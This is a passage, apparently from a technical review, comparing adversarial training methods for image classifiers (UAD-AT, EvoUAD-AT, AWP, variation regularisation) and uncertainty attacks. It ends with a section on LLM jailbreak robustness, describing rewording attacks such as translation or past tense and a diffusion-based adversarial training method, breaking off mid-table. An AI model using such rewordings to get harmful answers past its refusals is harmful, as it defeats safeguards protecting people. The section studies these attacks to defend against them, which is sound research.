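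The module is meant to produce more varied attacks, so it is odd that it improves accuracy most on clean images. One possible reason is the weight $\beta$, since a lower value raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. UAD-AT uses 4 on CIFAR-10, but the 2024 paper does not report whether the TRADES baseline used 4 or the more common 6. If the baseline used 6, $\beta$ explains part of the clean gain but not the robust gain, and the true robust gain is larger than the table shows.

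UAD-AT's separate batch normalisation layers for attacked images may also contribute to its results, but the ablation does not test them separately. Its first row has exactly the same scores as TRADES in the main comparison, so it is presumably the same network, which may have had only one set of these layers. If so, the difference between the first and second rows reflects both the added layers and the resampling.

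A different experiment limits how much either change could matter. When Dong and colleagues replaced the estimated spread with unit-sized noise around the attacked image's statistics, clean accuracy was 82.34 per cent, no better than for TRADES. That variant presumably kept the full module's $\beta$ and normalisation layers. However, the noise itself may have reduced clean accuracy and so hidden a benefit from the other changes.

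Every row of the ablation except the first includes resampling, so the ablation does not test adding the reference and gradient matching to TRADES alone. It therefore leaves open whether these losses need an adversarial distribution. UIAT provides partial evidence, since it also uses a target with lowered loss but attacks each image only once. It gains 2.6 points over TRADES on clean images and 0.2 under AutoAttack.

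### Synthetic data and larger networks

The strongest published networks train on generated images as well as the original photographs. Dong and colleagues tested UAD-AT this way, with a million synthetic images from one of two diffusion models, DDPM and the newer EDM, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. On CIFAR-10, each batch contained seven synthetic images for every three original ones. The table compares UAD-AT with a baseline, an earlier published method that used images from the same generator.

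| Network and generator | Clean accuracy (%), plain → UAD-AT | AutoAttack accuracy (%), plain → UAD-AT | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation ResNet-18, DDPM | 83.53 → 87.67 | 56.66 → 59.17 | 2.51 |
| WRN-28-10, DDPM | 85.97 → 89.02 | 60.73 → 61.94 | 1.21 |
| WRN-28-10, EDM | 91.12 → 91.46 | 63.35 → 64.03 | 0.68 |
| WRN-70-16, EDM | 91.98 → 92.10 | 65.54 → 66.17 | 0.63 |

WRN stands for wide residual network, and the numbers give its depth and width. EvoUAD-AT raises robust accuracy in the last row by 0.71 points, to 66.25 per cent. It makes about 2 per cent fewer errors under AutoAttack than the plain network, whereas UAD-AT on a ResNet-18 without extra data makes 6 per cent fewer than TRADES. The gain on clean images falls from 4.1 points in the first row to 0.1 in the last.

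The gain halves between the first and second rows, where only the network grows, and nearly halves again between the second and third, where only the generator changes. CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern, with AutoAttack gains of 1.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 points. ADT's lead also shrank when it was compared with a stronger baseline.

With synthetic DDPM images, APT no longer improved robustness over the plain baseline. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.33 per cent against the baseline's 56.66 on the smaller network, and 60.18 against 60.73 on the larger. It was also slightly below the baseline on both networks for CIFAR-100. APT's clean accuracy was 0.5 to 2.8 points higher in these four comparisons, so it still traded a little robustness for clean accuracy. UIAT kept most of its benefit with these images. Its robust accuracy was within 0.7 points of UAD-AT's on both CIFAR-10 networks, and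 its clean accuracy was slightly higher than UAD-AT's on the smaller CIFAR-100 network.

The shrinking gain fits better with the idea that UAD-AT's altered features act mainly as extra training data, as Dong and colleagues suggest in explaining robust overfitting. Those features should contribute less once a million new images are added. If UAD-AT helped mainly by repairing the one-to-one mapping, more images should not remove the benefit, because PGD-AT and TRADES still attack each additional image only once per update. However, a stronger baseline also leaves fewer and probably harder errors to correct, so any method might gain less.

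Better data and larger networks have so far improved robustness more than better use of each image. Replacing DDPM images with EDM images raised the plain WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.6 points, more than twice the gain from UAD-AT with DDPM images. The two baselines come from different papers, so other training settings may have contributed. The RobustBench leader, a larger network trained with 300 times as many synthetic images, scores about 7.5 points higher under AutoAttack than EvoUAD-AT's best result.

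### How fair is the comparison?

#### Tuning and training time

Dong and colleagues chose the weights of the two alignment losses by cross-validation on CIFAR-10 and used them without retuning on every other dataset, where UAD-AT still came first. They changed $\beta$ only for SVHN, setting it to 3.

The baselines for UAD-AT look reasonable, though not the best available. The TRADES baseline scores 48.9 per cent under AutoAttack, close to the 49.1 per cent that Bui and colleagues obtained with the same architecture. The PGD-AT baseline scores 51.4 per cent under PGD-20, while Rice and colleagues reached 53.1 per cent under a ten-step attack with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped early. The ten extra steps in PGD-20 usually lower accuracy by only a fraction of a point, so a better-tuned PGD-AT might reduce UAD-AT's lead under PGD from 4.3 points to around three.

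The choice of baselines matters more. The 2024 comparison omits adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which changes the network's weights as well as the images in the direction that raises the loss. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained a wide residual network with each of seven methods under identical conditions. Adding AWP to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.9 to 55.9 per cent. UAD-AT improved on TRADES by about the same amount on a ResNet-18, but AWP doesn't need a model of how adversarial examples vary. AWP and UAD-AT might also work together, since they change different parts of the training.

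UAD-AT takes 33 per cent longer per pass than PGD-AT, and 20 or 52 per cent longer than TRADES, depending on which of two published TRADES timings one uses. A defender could use the extra time to train a somewhat larger network instead, and no comparison at equal training time shows which choice is better. UAD-AT is faster than APT, taking 3.93 minutes per pass against 4.35.

#### Variation between runs

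Sournac and colleagues trained every network with three random seeds, which gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy varies by chance. With basic image augmentation, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.35 points for TRADES and 0.49 for PGD-AT. If the standard deviation for Dong and colleagues' networks is also about 0.35 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. UAD-AT's leads of 3.1 points over TRADES and 1.7 over ARoW would then be six times and more than three times that size, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

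The smaller differences are less certain. The benign reference added 0.17 points of robust accuracy without gradient matching and 0.91 points with it. This suggests that the two components reinforce each other, but the 0.74-point difference combines four runs and would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. UAD-AT's leads of 0.5 to 0.7 points with EDM images are also hard to judge from one run each, although it led in all four comparisons.

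Results vary much more between runs in some settings. With AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image, TRADES averaged 47.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 7.8, so a single unlucky run could change a ranking. Augmentation also changes the averages. PGD-AT combined with AWP had a clean accuracy of 85.3 per cent with basic augmentation and 81.4 per cent with AugMix, a difference nearly as large as UAD-AT's gain in clean accuracy over TRADES.

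#### Replication and adapted attacks

An independent replication would be more informative than further significance calculations. The papers on UAD-AT, APT and UIAT all have Junhao Dong as first author, and Sournac and colleagues test none of the three methods.

Dong and colleagues describe all their evaluations as adaptive, which is correct in the narrow sense that the attacks use the finished network's gradients. UAD-AT's accuracy also drops only slightly from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, whereas feature scattering lost more than 30 points. A test adapted specifically to UAD-AT would target weaknesses that its training does not cover. Resampling never alters a feature channel's spatial pattern, so such an attack could maximise the change in that pattern as well as the classification error. AutoAttack may already find such perturbations, but it does not search for them specifically.

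### Does a robust network know when it is wrong?

Even UAD-AT misclassifies almost half of the CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack. A system that could detect the doubtful cases might pass them to a person instead of classifying them. Selective classification does this by accepting a prediction only if an uncertainty score is below a threshold. The usual score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share.

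Two networks with the same accuracy can differ in how well their uncertainty scores identify errors. Suppose each network classifies four images and gets one wrong. If the first network is most uncertain about its error, a threshold can reject that image and accept the three correct ones, but if the second is least uncertain about its error, any threshold that accepts an image also accepts the error.

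Sournac and colleagues measure the difference with a score called AUGRC. It is the share of all images that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible coverage (the share of images accepted). In the example, averaging over one, two, three and four accepted images gives 6.25 per cent for the good ordering and 25 per cent for the bad one.

AUGRC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a network with more errors has a worse AUGRC even if it ranks them perfectly. With an error rate $e$ and perfect ranking, the system accepts all the correct predictions before any errors. Accepted errors, as a share of all predictions, therefore stay at zero up to a coverage of $1-e$ and then climb to $e$. The area under that curve is $e^2/2$, while random ranking gives $e/2$. At an accuracy of 51.6 per cent, these values are 11.7 and 24.2 per cent.

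The table applies this floor to the CIFAR-10 results with basic augmentation. IKL-AT is a TRADES-like method with a modified KL divergence, and TRADES-EMFF combines evidence from several sets of features. EV-AT is Sournac and colleagues' own method. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | AUGRC under AutoAttack | Floor at that accuracy | Excess over floor |
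|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.63 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 53.57 | 11.64 | 10.78 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 52.92 | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 |
| TRADES with AWP | 55.85 | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.35 | 14.03 | 12.33 | 1.70 |
| EV-AT | 55.38 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

In Sournac and colleagues' results under attack, IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP have the lowest, and therefore best, AUGRC of the six earlier methods, although the paper describes them as comparatively weak on this measure. They are weak only after allowing for accuracy, because they make fewer errors than PGD-AT but rank them clearly worse. When results are averaged over clean and attacked images and four kinds of augmentation, IKL-AT's worse ranking outweighs its higher accuracy. Its accuracy is 69.9 per cent against 68.1 for PGD-AT, but its AUGRC is 8.00 against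 7.85.

The four methods with the largest excess all penalize differences between the attacked prediction and the clean one, as TRADES does. This penalty lowers confidence on correctly classified clean images, so some of them might end up with confidence as low as that of misclassified images. UAD-AT's penalty acts on the benign reference instead, so UAD-AT could do better or worse than TRADES. Computing its AUGRC would require only the trained network's predictions.

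A system may have to refuse most attacked images to keep its errors low. For networks trained with AugMix, Sournac and colleagues measured the share of AutoAttack images a system could accept while keeping errors to 5 per cent of its answers. It was 26 per cent for TRADES with AWP, 23 per cent for IKL-AT and 18 per cent for TRADES-EMFF.

#### Training on evidence

EV-AT is designed to improve both accuracy and ranking. Its network outputs one number $\alpha_k \ge 1$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The prediction is the mean, $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_k$. With two classes, (4, 1) and (40, 10) both predict the first class with a probability of 0.8, but the second represents ten times as much evidence. Training fits the Dirichlet to the label on clean images and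 penalises changes in $\log \alpha_k$ under attack, including changes that leave the prediction the same.

This distribution describes the network's uncertainty about one image, whereas the adversarial distributions of ADT and UAD-AT describe how an attack might vary. The rejection rule uses the entropy of the mean, which is the same for (4, 1) and (40, 10), so it ignores the amount of evidence. Any benefit must therefore come from how the evidence affects training.

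Averaged over the four augmentations, EV-AT reached 71.8 per cent accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52 (lower is better), compared with 70.3 and 7.68 for the best earlier method, TRADES with AWP. With basic augmentation, the accuracy gain comes from clean images, since IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP are both slightly more accurate under AutoAttack. The result also depends on EV-AT's use of AWP. Without AWP, EV-AT's AUGRC in the AugMix setting rises from 6.67 to 8.21, which is worse than plain PGD-AT's 7.93.

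#### Confidence in CLIP

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 90 per cent of the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. If only 60 per cent are, the gap is 30 points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all levels of confidence. A network can rank its errors perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its confidences are too high.

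*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studied calibration in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. On many of the 16 datasets tested, CLIP's uncertainty fell under AutoAttack at 1/255, when ideally it would rise, so CLIP made more errors and was more confident. Attacks can easily have this effect, because an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can keep increasing the loss by raising the wrong class's probability after the predicted label has flipped.

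Their remedy, UCAT, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images and keeps its outputs close to those for clean images. Like EV-AT, it treats the outputs as a Dirichlet distribution, so that both the prediction and the amount of evidence should be preserved under attack. Lu and colleagues report that with UCAT, uncertainty rises under attack, as it should, and calibration error is lower than for the earlier methods they tested.

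| Fine-tuning loss | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 64.45 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 43.83 | 28.74 |
| The same, plus matching class probabilities | 45.05 | 28.80 |
| The same, plus matching Dirichlet distributions (UCAT) | 54.17 | 30.58 |

Averaged over the 16 datasets, matching whole Dirichlet distributions mostly restored clean accuracy lost in fine-tuning. The size of the advantage may depend on how heavily each version weights the matching term, since a stronger pull towards the clean outputs should preserve more of CLIP's original ability in both versions. UCAT scored 4.3 points higher than TGA-ZSR, the strongest earlier method, on clean images, but less than 0.1 points higher under AutoAttack.

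The averages also hide two datasets on which UCAT was less robust than cross-entropy alone. AutoAttack accuracy on satellite images (EuroSAT) was 2.3 per cent with UCAT and 11.4 per cent with cross-entropy alone. On tissue images (PCAM), it was 29.5 per cent and 46.8 per cent. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP handles such images poorly, so its outputs on clean images contain little worth preserving. TRADES has the same problem when the model's prediction on the clean image is wrong.

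#### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

If a system rejects uncertain inputs, an attacker has reason to target its uncertainty estimates. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two such attacks. An over-confidence attack lowers the entropy of a doubtful prediction so that the system accepts it. An under-confidence attack raises the entropy, which could send a hospital's reviewers many cases that need no review. An earlier attack by Galil and El-Yaniv makes correct predictions look uncertain and wrong ones look confident without changing any predicted label.

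Ledda and colleagues measure vulnerability by the uncertainty span, the range of entropy that an attacker can reach within the allowed perturbations. Suppose an attacker can move a two-class network's probability for the predicted class anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The entropy then varies from 0.33 to 0.67, a span of about 0.35. If the attacker could move the probability anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 1, the span would be almost 0.69, the largest possible with two classes.

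They argue that adversarial training narrows the span without any special defence, because it makes predictions less confident and less sensitive to small changes. They tested robust networks from RobustBench on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and report that the results support this argument.

A network can have a small span and still rank its errors poorly, so this conclusion need not conflict with the benchmark in which several robust methods ranked their errors worse. For example, a network that gave every class the same probability on every image would have a span of zero, but its uncertainty would be useless for finding errors. For a ranking to hold under attack, the span also has to be small compared with the differences in uncertainty between images. If a correct prediction has an entropy of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.50, an attacker who can shift each by 0.06 in either direction can reverse their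 order. UAD-AT rewards a network for giving the same prediction across altered features, which might narrow the span, but it has no term that keeps the uncertainty of wrong predictions above that of correct ones.

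## Do distributional methods withstand attack types they were not trained on?

Published tests mostly do not settle this question. Distributional methods resist new attack algorithms within the norm and radius used in training, but most of their results for other norms and larger radii come from networks trained on that same norm or radius. The clearest exception is a test of EvoUAD-AT, which loses its advantage over TRADES as the attack radius doubles. Methods built to resist unseen attacks become more robust to them but usually lose one to three points of clean accuracy. In language models, training on a wider range of prompts has greatly improved resistance to prompts from the same generator, but evidence that it helps against other rewordings is missing.

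### Which attacks did each method face?

The table lists the main tests that each method faced. A dash means that the main experiments include no such test.

| Method | New algorithm, same ball | Larger radius than in training | Another norm | Another kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADT | Six white-box attacks, SPSA, examples made for other networks | – | – | – |
| UDR | AutoAttack | MNIST, PGD only | Original $\ell_2$ version of CW | – |
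| Wasserstein fine-tuning | PGD-20 | – | – | – |
| EvoUAD-AT | AutoAttack | Up to 16/255 | – | Corruptions, after training at 1/255 |

The gaps in the evidence for ADT are consistent with its claims, since Dong and colleagues claim only better robustness across attacks within one threat model and leave other threat models to future work. UDR's gain under the $\ell_2$ version of CW is the closest result to evidence of robustness across norms, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single gradient-based attack, which masked gradients can cause to fail.

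#### Larger radii

Dong and colleagues did test how well EvoUAD-AT transfers to radii larger than the one used in training, in the comparison with TRADES mentioned earlier. After training at 8/255, EvoUAD-AT led under AutoAttack up to 14/255, but TRADES led by 0.76 points at 16/255.

EvoUAD-AT led TRADES by 3.1 points at 8/255 in the main comparison. If these are the same networks, its accuracy fell about 3.9 points more than that of TRADES when the radius doubled to 16/255. Its lead just outside the ball therefore seems to be left over from its lead inside, and its robustness seems to carry over to larger radii somewhat less well. Any lead would shrink as both accuracies approach zero, but this can't explain why EvoUAD-AT fell behind.

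The result is different when training uses the larger radius too. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Radius in training and testing | Clean, TRADES | Clean, EvoUAD-AT | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, EvoUAD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.45 | 86.83 | 48.88 | 52.02 |
| 10/255 | 82.28 | 83.66 | 38.55 | 41.43 |
| 12/255 | 79.37 | 80.51 | 31.84 | 35.90 |
| 16/255 | 74.89 | 75.78 | 18.70 | 22.59 |

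EvoUAD-AT leads by 2.9 to 4.1 points under AutoAttack in every row, so it handles large perturbations when trained on them. The clean accuracies are harder to interpret. Between 8/255 and 10/255, EvoUAD-AT loses 3.2 points and TRADES only 0.2, which cuts the clean lead from 4.4 points to 1.4. The weight $\beta$ is again a possible reason, if the TRADES baseline used a higher value at 8/255 than at the larger radii.

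#### Another norm

Dong and colleagues trained new networks on $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 128/255, about 0.5, and attacked them in the same norm, so the $\ell_2$ results for EvoUAD-AT do not test transfer to an unseen attack type. AutoAttack accuracy was 70.02 per cent for EvoUAD-AT, 68.31 for TRADES and 67.11 for PGD-AT. EvoUAD-AT also had the highest clean accuracy, 89.63 per cent against 87.38 for TRADES.

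EvoUAD-AT makes about 5 per cent fewer errors under attack than TRADES here, and 6 per cent fewer in the $\ell_\infty$ comparison. The method thus works about equally well in either norm when training and testing use the same one. One could measure transfer without further training by attacking the existing 8/255 networks with $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 0.5, pixel displacements and recolouring, all of which OODRobustBench already includes.

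#### Corruptions

CIFAR-10-C contains test images with synthetic noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. Nobody optimises this damage against the network, so it is usually milder than an attack. For this test, Dong and colleagues trained every method at a radius of only 1/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 91.45 | 79.37 | 12.08 |
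| TRADES | 92.35 | 80.54 | 11.81 |
| APT | 92.02 | 80.15 | 11.87 |
| ARoW | 92.19 | 82.75 | 9.44 |
| EvoUAD-AT | 94.16 | 84.21 | 9.95 |

Training on a distribution doesn't guarantee that a model handles corruptions better. EvoUAD-AT scores 3.7 points higher than TRADES on corrupted images, but it also scores 1.8 points higher on clean images. ARoW, which trains on one attacked image at a time, has a smaller drop from clean to corrupted images. APT, which trains on a distribution of features, does slightly worse than TRADES.

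The comparison also lacks a network without adversarial training, which would show whether adversarial training helps here at all. It doesn't cover the 8/255 networks either, so robustness to corruptions and robustness to AutoAttack were measured on different networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, in networks trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data. Using its evaluation design would fill several gaps in the table of tests, since it evaluates networks on clean images, on corruptions and under AutoAttack in three norms.

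### Two reasons why robustness drops

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, split the gap between training loss and loss under an unseen attack into two parts. Let $S$ be the threat model used in training and $T$ the attacker's. Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average worst-case loss on new images under each, and $\hat{L}_S$ the loss under $S$ on the training images. The sample gap, $L_S - \hat{L}_S$, comes from the change of images, and the threat-model gap, $L_T - L_S$, comes from the change of attack.

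Suppose a network misclassifies 20 per cent of attacked training images, 45 per cent of new images under the same attack and 60 per cent of new images under a wider one. With error rate as the loss, the sample gap is 25 points and the threat-model gap is 15. Robust overfitting widens the sample gap. Most distributional methods for images add variety around each training image, which can plausibly shrink the sample gap, as extra images do, but these methods have no term aimed at the threat-model gap.

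The 2022 paper's formal definition of an unforeseen attack is narrow, because it requires $T$ to contain everything in $S$ and more. If a model is trained on an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 16/255 qualifies. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 does not, because it leaves out part of the training ball, but the union of the $\ell_2$ ball and the training ball does.

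### Training on several attack types

The obvious way to close the threat-model gap is to enlarge $S$. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives for this. MAX trains on whichever known attack gives the highest loss on each image, while AVG trains on the average loss over all of them. If an $\ell_2$ attack on an image gives a loss of 2.0 and a warp gives 0.4, MAX uses only the $\ell_2$ attack and AVG minimises the mean, 1.2. AVG amounts to a uniform distribution over attack types. If the attacker may choose the distribution instead, it can put all the weight on the attack with the highest loss, which gives MAX. For the same reason, the worst distribution over perturbations puts all its weight on a single one.

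In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) compared these objectives on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network. They trained on four attacks: $\ell_2$ at 0.5, $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255, StAdv (which displaces pixels slightly) and ReColor. In the "all four" column, an image counts only if the network withstands every attack.

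| Training | Clean (%) | Mean of four attacks (%) | All four (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| AVG | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |

A network trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks had a clean accuracy of 91.2 per cent, about seven points higher than MAX and more than three points higher than AVG. But when an attacker can choose among the four attacks, MAX correctly classifies seven more images in every hundred than AVG. Picking one attack at random for each batch does about as well as AVG in a quarter of the time.

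Since training included all four attacks, the table does not measure accuracy under unseen ones. Another part of the experiment does, and there the result evidently depended on which attacks training included as well as how many. Dai and colleagues took the $\ell_2$-trained network and continued training with MAX on $\ell_2$ and StAdv. Accuracy under the unseen $\ell_\infty$ attack fell from 28.4 to 12.5 per cent, while accuracy under ReColor, also unseen, rose from 44.9 to 49.0 per cent. When they then added $\ell_\infty$ to the training attacks, accuracy under ReColor rose to 65.7 per cent.

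*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also describes the gains from multi-attack training, new losses, larger networks and ensembles as limited. The remark about new losses applies to the family that includes UAD-AT, although the paper's review of the field names only TRADES and MART.

#### A perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2021, also enlarges $S$, but with a single attack. It limits the LPIPS distance between the original and perturbed images, which compares the activations they produce in a neural network. A small LPIPS distance allows faint noise, a slight warp or a change of tint, so one attack can use all three. Networks trained this way resisted $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations, recolouring and spatial changes, although their training did not include those specific attacks.

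Dai and colleagues question whether these attacks were unseen. The LPIPS attack was the strongest tested, and its perturbation set contains a large part of the others. On this view, perceptual training works mostly by covering the test attacks in advance, which is useful to a defender but does not show that it extrapolates to new ones. Adding a penalty on the network's features, described next, improved accuracy under the LPIPS attack by 21 per cent over perceptual training alone.

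### Limiting how far an attack can move the output

Variation regularisation, the penalty in question, acts on the threat-model gap. Dai and colleagues define the variation of a network's features $h$ over a threat model $N$ as

$$\mathcal{V}(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big],$$

the average over images of the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions. They prove that the threat-model gap is at most a constant times the variation over $T$. The constant depends on how fast the loss and the final layers can change.

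The trainer doesn't know the unseen attacks $T$, so the penalty uses the variation over the training attacks $S$. This helps only if a network that varies little over $S$ also varies little over $T$, which is an assumption about both the attacks and the network. The assumption seems safe if $T$ only has a slightly larger radius, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold for rotations after training on $\ell_\infty$ noise.

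The 2025 paper uses a closely related penalty, adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation (ALR), which measures the distance from the clean image's logits to the furthest attacked ones. Suppose the gap between the top two logits is 4 on a clean image and an attacker can move it anywhere from 1 to 5. The variation in the gap is then 4 (from 1 to 5), and the ALR distance is 3 (from 4 to 1). Both penalties push the network to respond less to the attack, even though the predicted label never changes. The variation is always between one and two times the ALR distance, because the clean image is one of the allowed versions.

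A new theorem accompanying ALR drops the requirement that $T$ contain $S$ and bounds the difference in loss between two attacks by a multiple of the sum of the logit movements each can cause. The bound is loose. Cross-entropy can change by up to $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of movement, so if the known attack moves the logits by 0.5 and the unseen one by 2, the bound is 3.5, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The theorem also requires a loss that is bounded and changes smoothly. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the error rate jumps at the decision boundary, so neither meets both conditions without modification. The case for the penalties therefore depends on experimental results.

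#### Gains on eleven unseen attacks

Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on a single attack and tested them on twelve, including warps, simulated snow, textures and image compression. The fourth column below gives the mean over the eleven attacks not used in training, calculated from their figures. Networks in the "noise" rows were trained with a penalty on the change in logits under uniform random noise instead of under an attack.

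| Training attack and penalty | Clean (%) | Training attack (%) | Mean, 11 unseen (%) | All 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, none | 91.1 | 70.0 | 41.9 | 0.1 |
| $\ell_2$, variation | 90.0 | 70.4 | 47.0 | 5.4 |
| $\ell_2$, ALR | 89.6 | 70.3 | 47.0 | 5.9 |
| $\ell_2$, noise | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, none | 85.5 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 1.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, variation | 82.6 | 51.5 | 50.4 | 5.1 |
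| $\ell_\infty$, ALR | 83.2 | 51.5 | 49.9 | 5.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 52.6 | 8.4 |

With $\ell_2$ training, variation regularisation raises accuracy on the unseen attacks by 5.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points. With $\ell_\infty$ training, it raises accuracy on the unseen attacks by only 2.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.0. Nearly all of that 2.0-point gain comes from StAdv and ReColor, and the average improvement on the other nine unseen attacks is about 0.3 points. No network withstands all twelve attacks on more than 8.4 per cent of images.

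The noise rows matter to the case for distributions because random noise, which involves no search for harmful points, improves the unseen mean at least as much as the adversarial penalties do. It also lowers accuracy by 10 points under the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training. When Dong and colleagues added strong random variation to feature statistics, accuracy within the ball also fell, but they did not test whether the variation helped outside the ball. Tuning a method for AutoAttack at the training radius could therefore remove variation that helps against unseen attacks.

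The noise may help simply because it is large. A Gaussian version of the penalty gave similar results with a standard deviation of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 51 brightness steps, far outside a ball with a radius of 8 steps. Noise of that size widens the set of inputs that training covers, so the result doesn't show that more samples within the ball would also help.

Some of the figures for the penalties may be too high. In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues doubled the weight on ALR after $\ell_2$ training, and accuracy under StAdv was 48.2 per cent instead of 17.4, with clean accuracy almost the same. This gain could be genuine, but ALR finds its logit distances with a single-step attack, and single-step training can mask gradients. The StAdv and ReColor tests take 20 optimisation steps and have no black-box counterpart to detect masking. For the $\ell_\infty$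 attack, they used the full AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack, and ALR still raised accuracy from 28.4 to 34.0 per cent, so at least part of the benefit is real.

ALR has almost the same form as the TRADES penalty, but it uses the Euclidean distance between logits instead of the KL divergence between predictions. UAD-AT's loss on predictions is a similar penalty, so it might also improve robustness to pixel displacements and recolouring. A test would have to compare UAD-AT with TRADES to attribute any such gain to the distribution, because PGD-AT has no such penalty and a gain over it could come from the penalty alone.

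#### Adding attacks as they appear

A defender may also prepare to adapt quickly to unexpected attacks. In continual robust training, the trainer starts with one known attack and fine-tunes the network for a few passes whenever a new one appears. This fine-tuning can make the network less robust to earlier attacks. Ten passes on StAdv alone lowered accuracy under the original $\ell_2$ attack from 69.7 to 45.5 per cent. When both the initial training and the fine-tuning used ALR, accuracy fell from 69.8 to 62.2 per cent.

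Dai and colleagues introduced the four attacks one at a time, and in each fine-tuning stage they trained more often on the attacks that the network resisted least. With ALR, the final network had 87.6 per cent clean accuracy and averaged 58.9 per cent over the four attacks. It withstood all four on 34.9 per cent of images, compared with 29.4 per cent without ALR. MAX training from scratch reached 37.4 per cent on that measure but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on all four attacks from the start gave better results than the sequence.

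### Covering prompts in language models

Large language models (LLMs) can also be vulnerable to attack types they were not trained on. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get a harmful answer anyway. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model may refuse a heavily optimised attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Such rewordings are ordinary language and require no knowledge of the model's weights.

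They attribute the weakness to the sample gap. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss around each prompt in a fixed dataset, but a few thousand prompts cover very little of what people might write. Searching harder around those prompts can't help with a request that is far from all of them.

#### How the method works

Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses a probability distribution over prompts and then attacks each prompt point-wise. It differs from the similarly named ADT, which keeps each image fixed and uses a distribution over its perturbations.

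DAT starts with a harmful response and generates prompts that could lead to it. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in the prompt for a fixed response because it models the two jointly, whereas ordinary LLMs model the response given the prompt. For each of about 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tested them on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that worked best.

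They then applied continuous adversarial training (CAT) to these 1,600 prompts. CAT perturbs the vectors that represent the words inside the model, because gradient steps are much easier there than in text. The attack maximises, and the trainer minimises,

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta),$$

where $y$ is the harmful response and $x+\delta$ the perturbed prompt. If the attack makes the harmful response four times as likely as the refusal, this loss is 1.39, and if training reverses the ratio, it is −1.39. A further term keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversation close to those it gave before. The perturbation has no practical size limit. Only the number of steps, 20 or 40, restrains the attack, so a fixed ball of the kind used for images plays no part.

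#### Results

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Columns two to five give the percentage of 100 harmful behaviours on which an attack succeeded, so lower is better. "Any attack" includes two further attacks, one that repeats the plain request many times and one in which another model rewrites it. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the model answers. MixAT is an earlier method that combines continuous attacks with attacks on the text.

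| Training | Diffusion-written prompts | Gradient-guided search | Random alterations | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98 | 39 | 99 | 100 | 66.0 |
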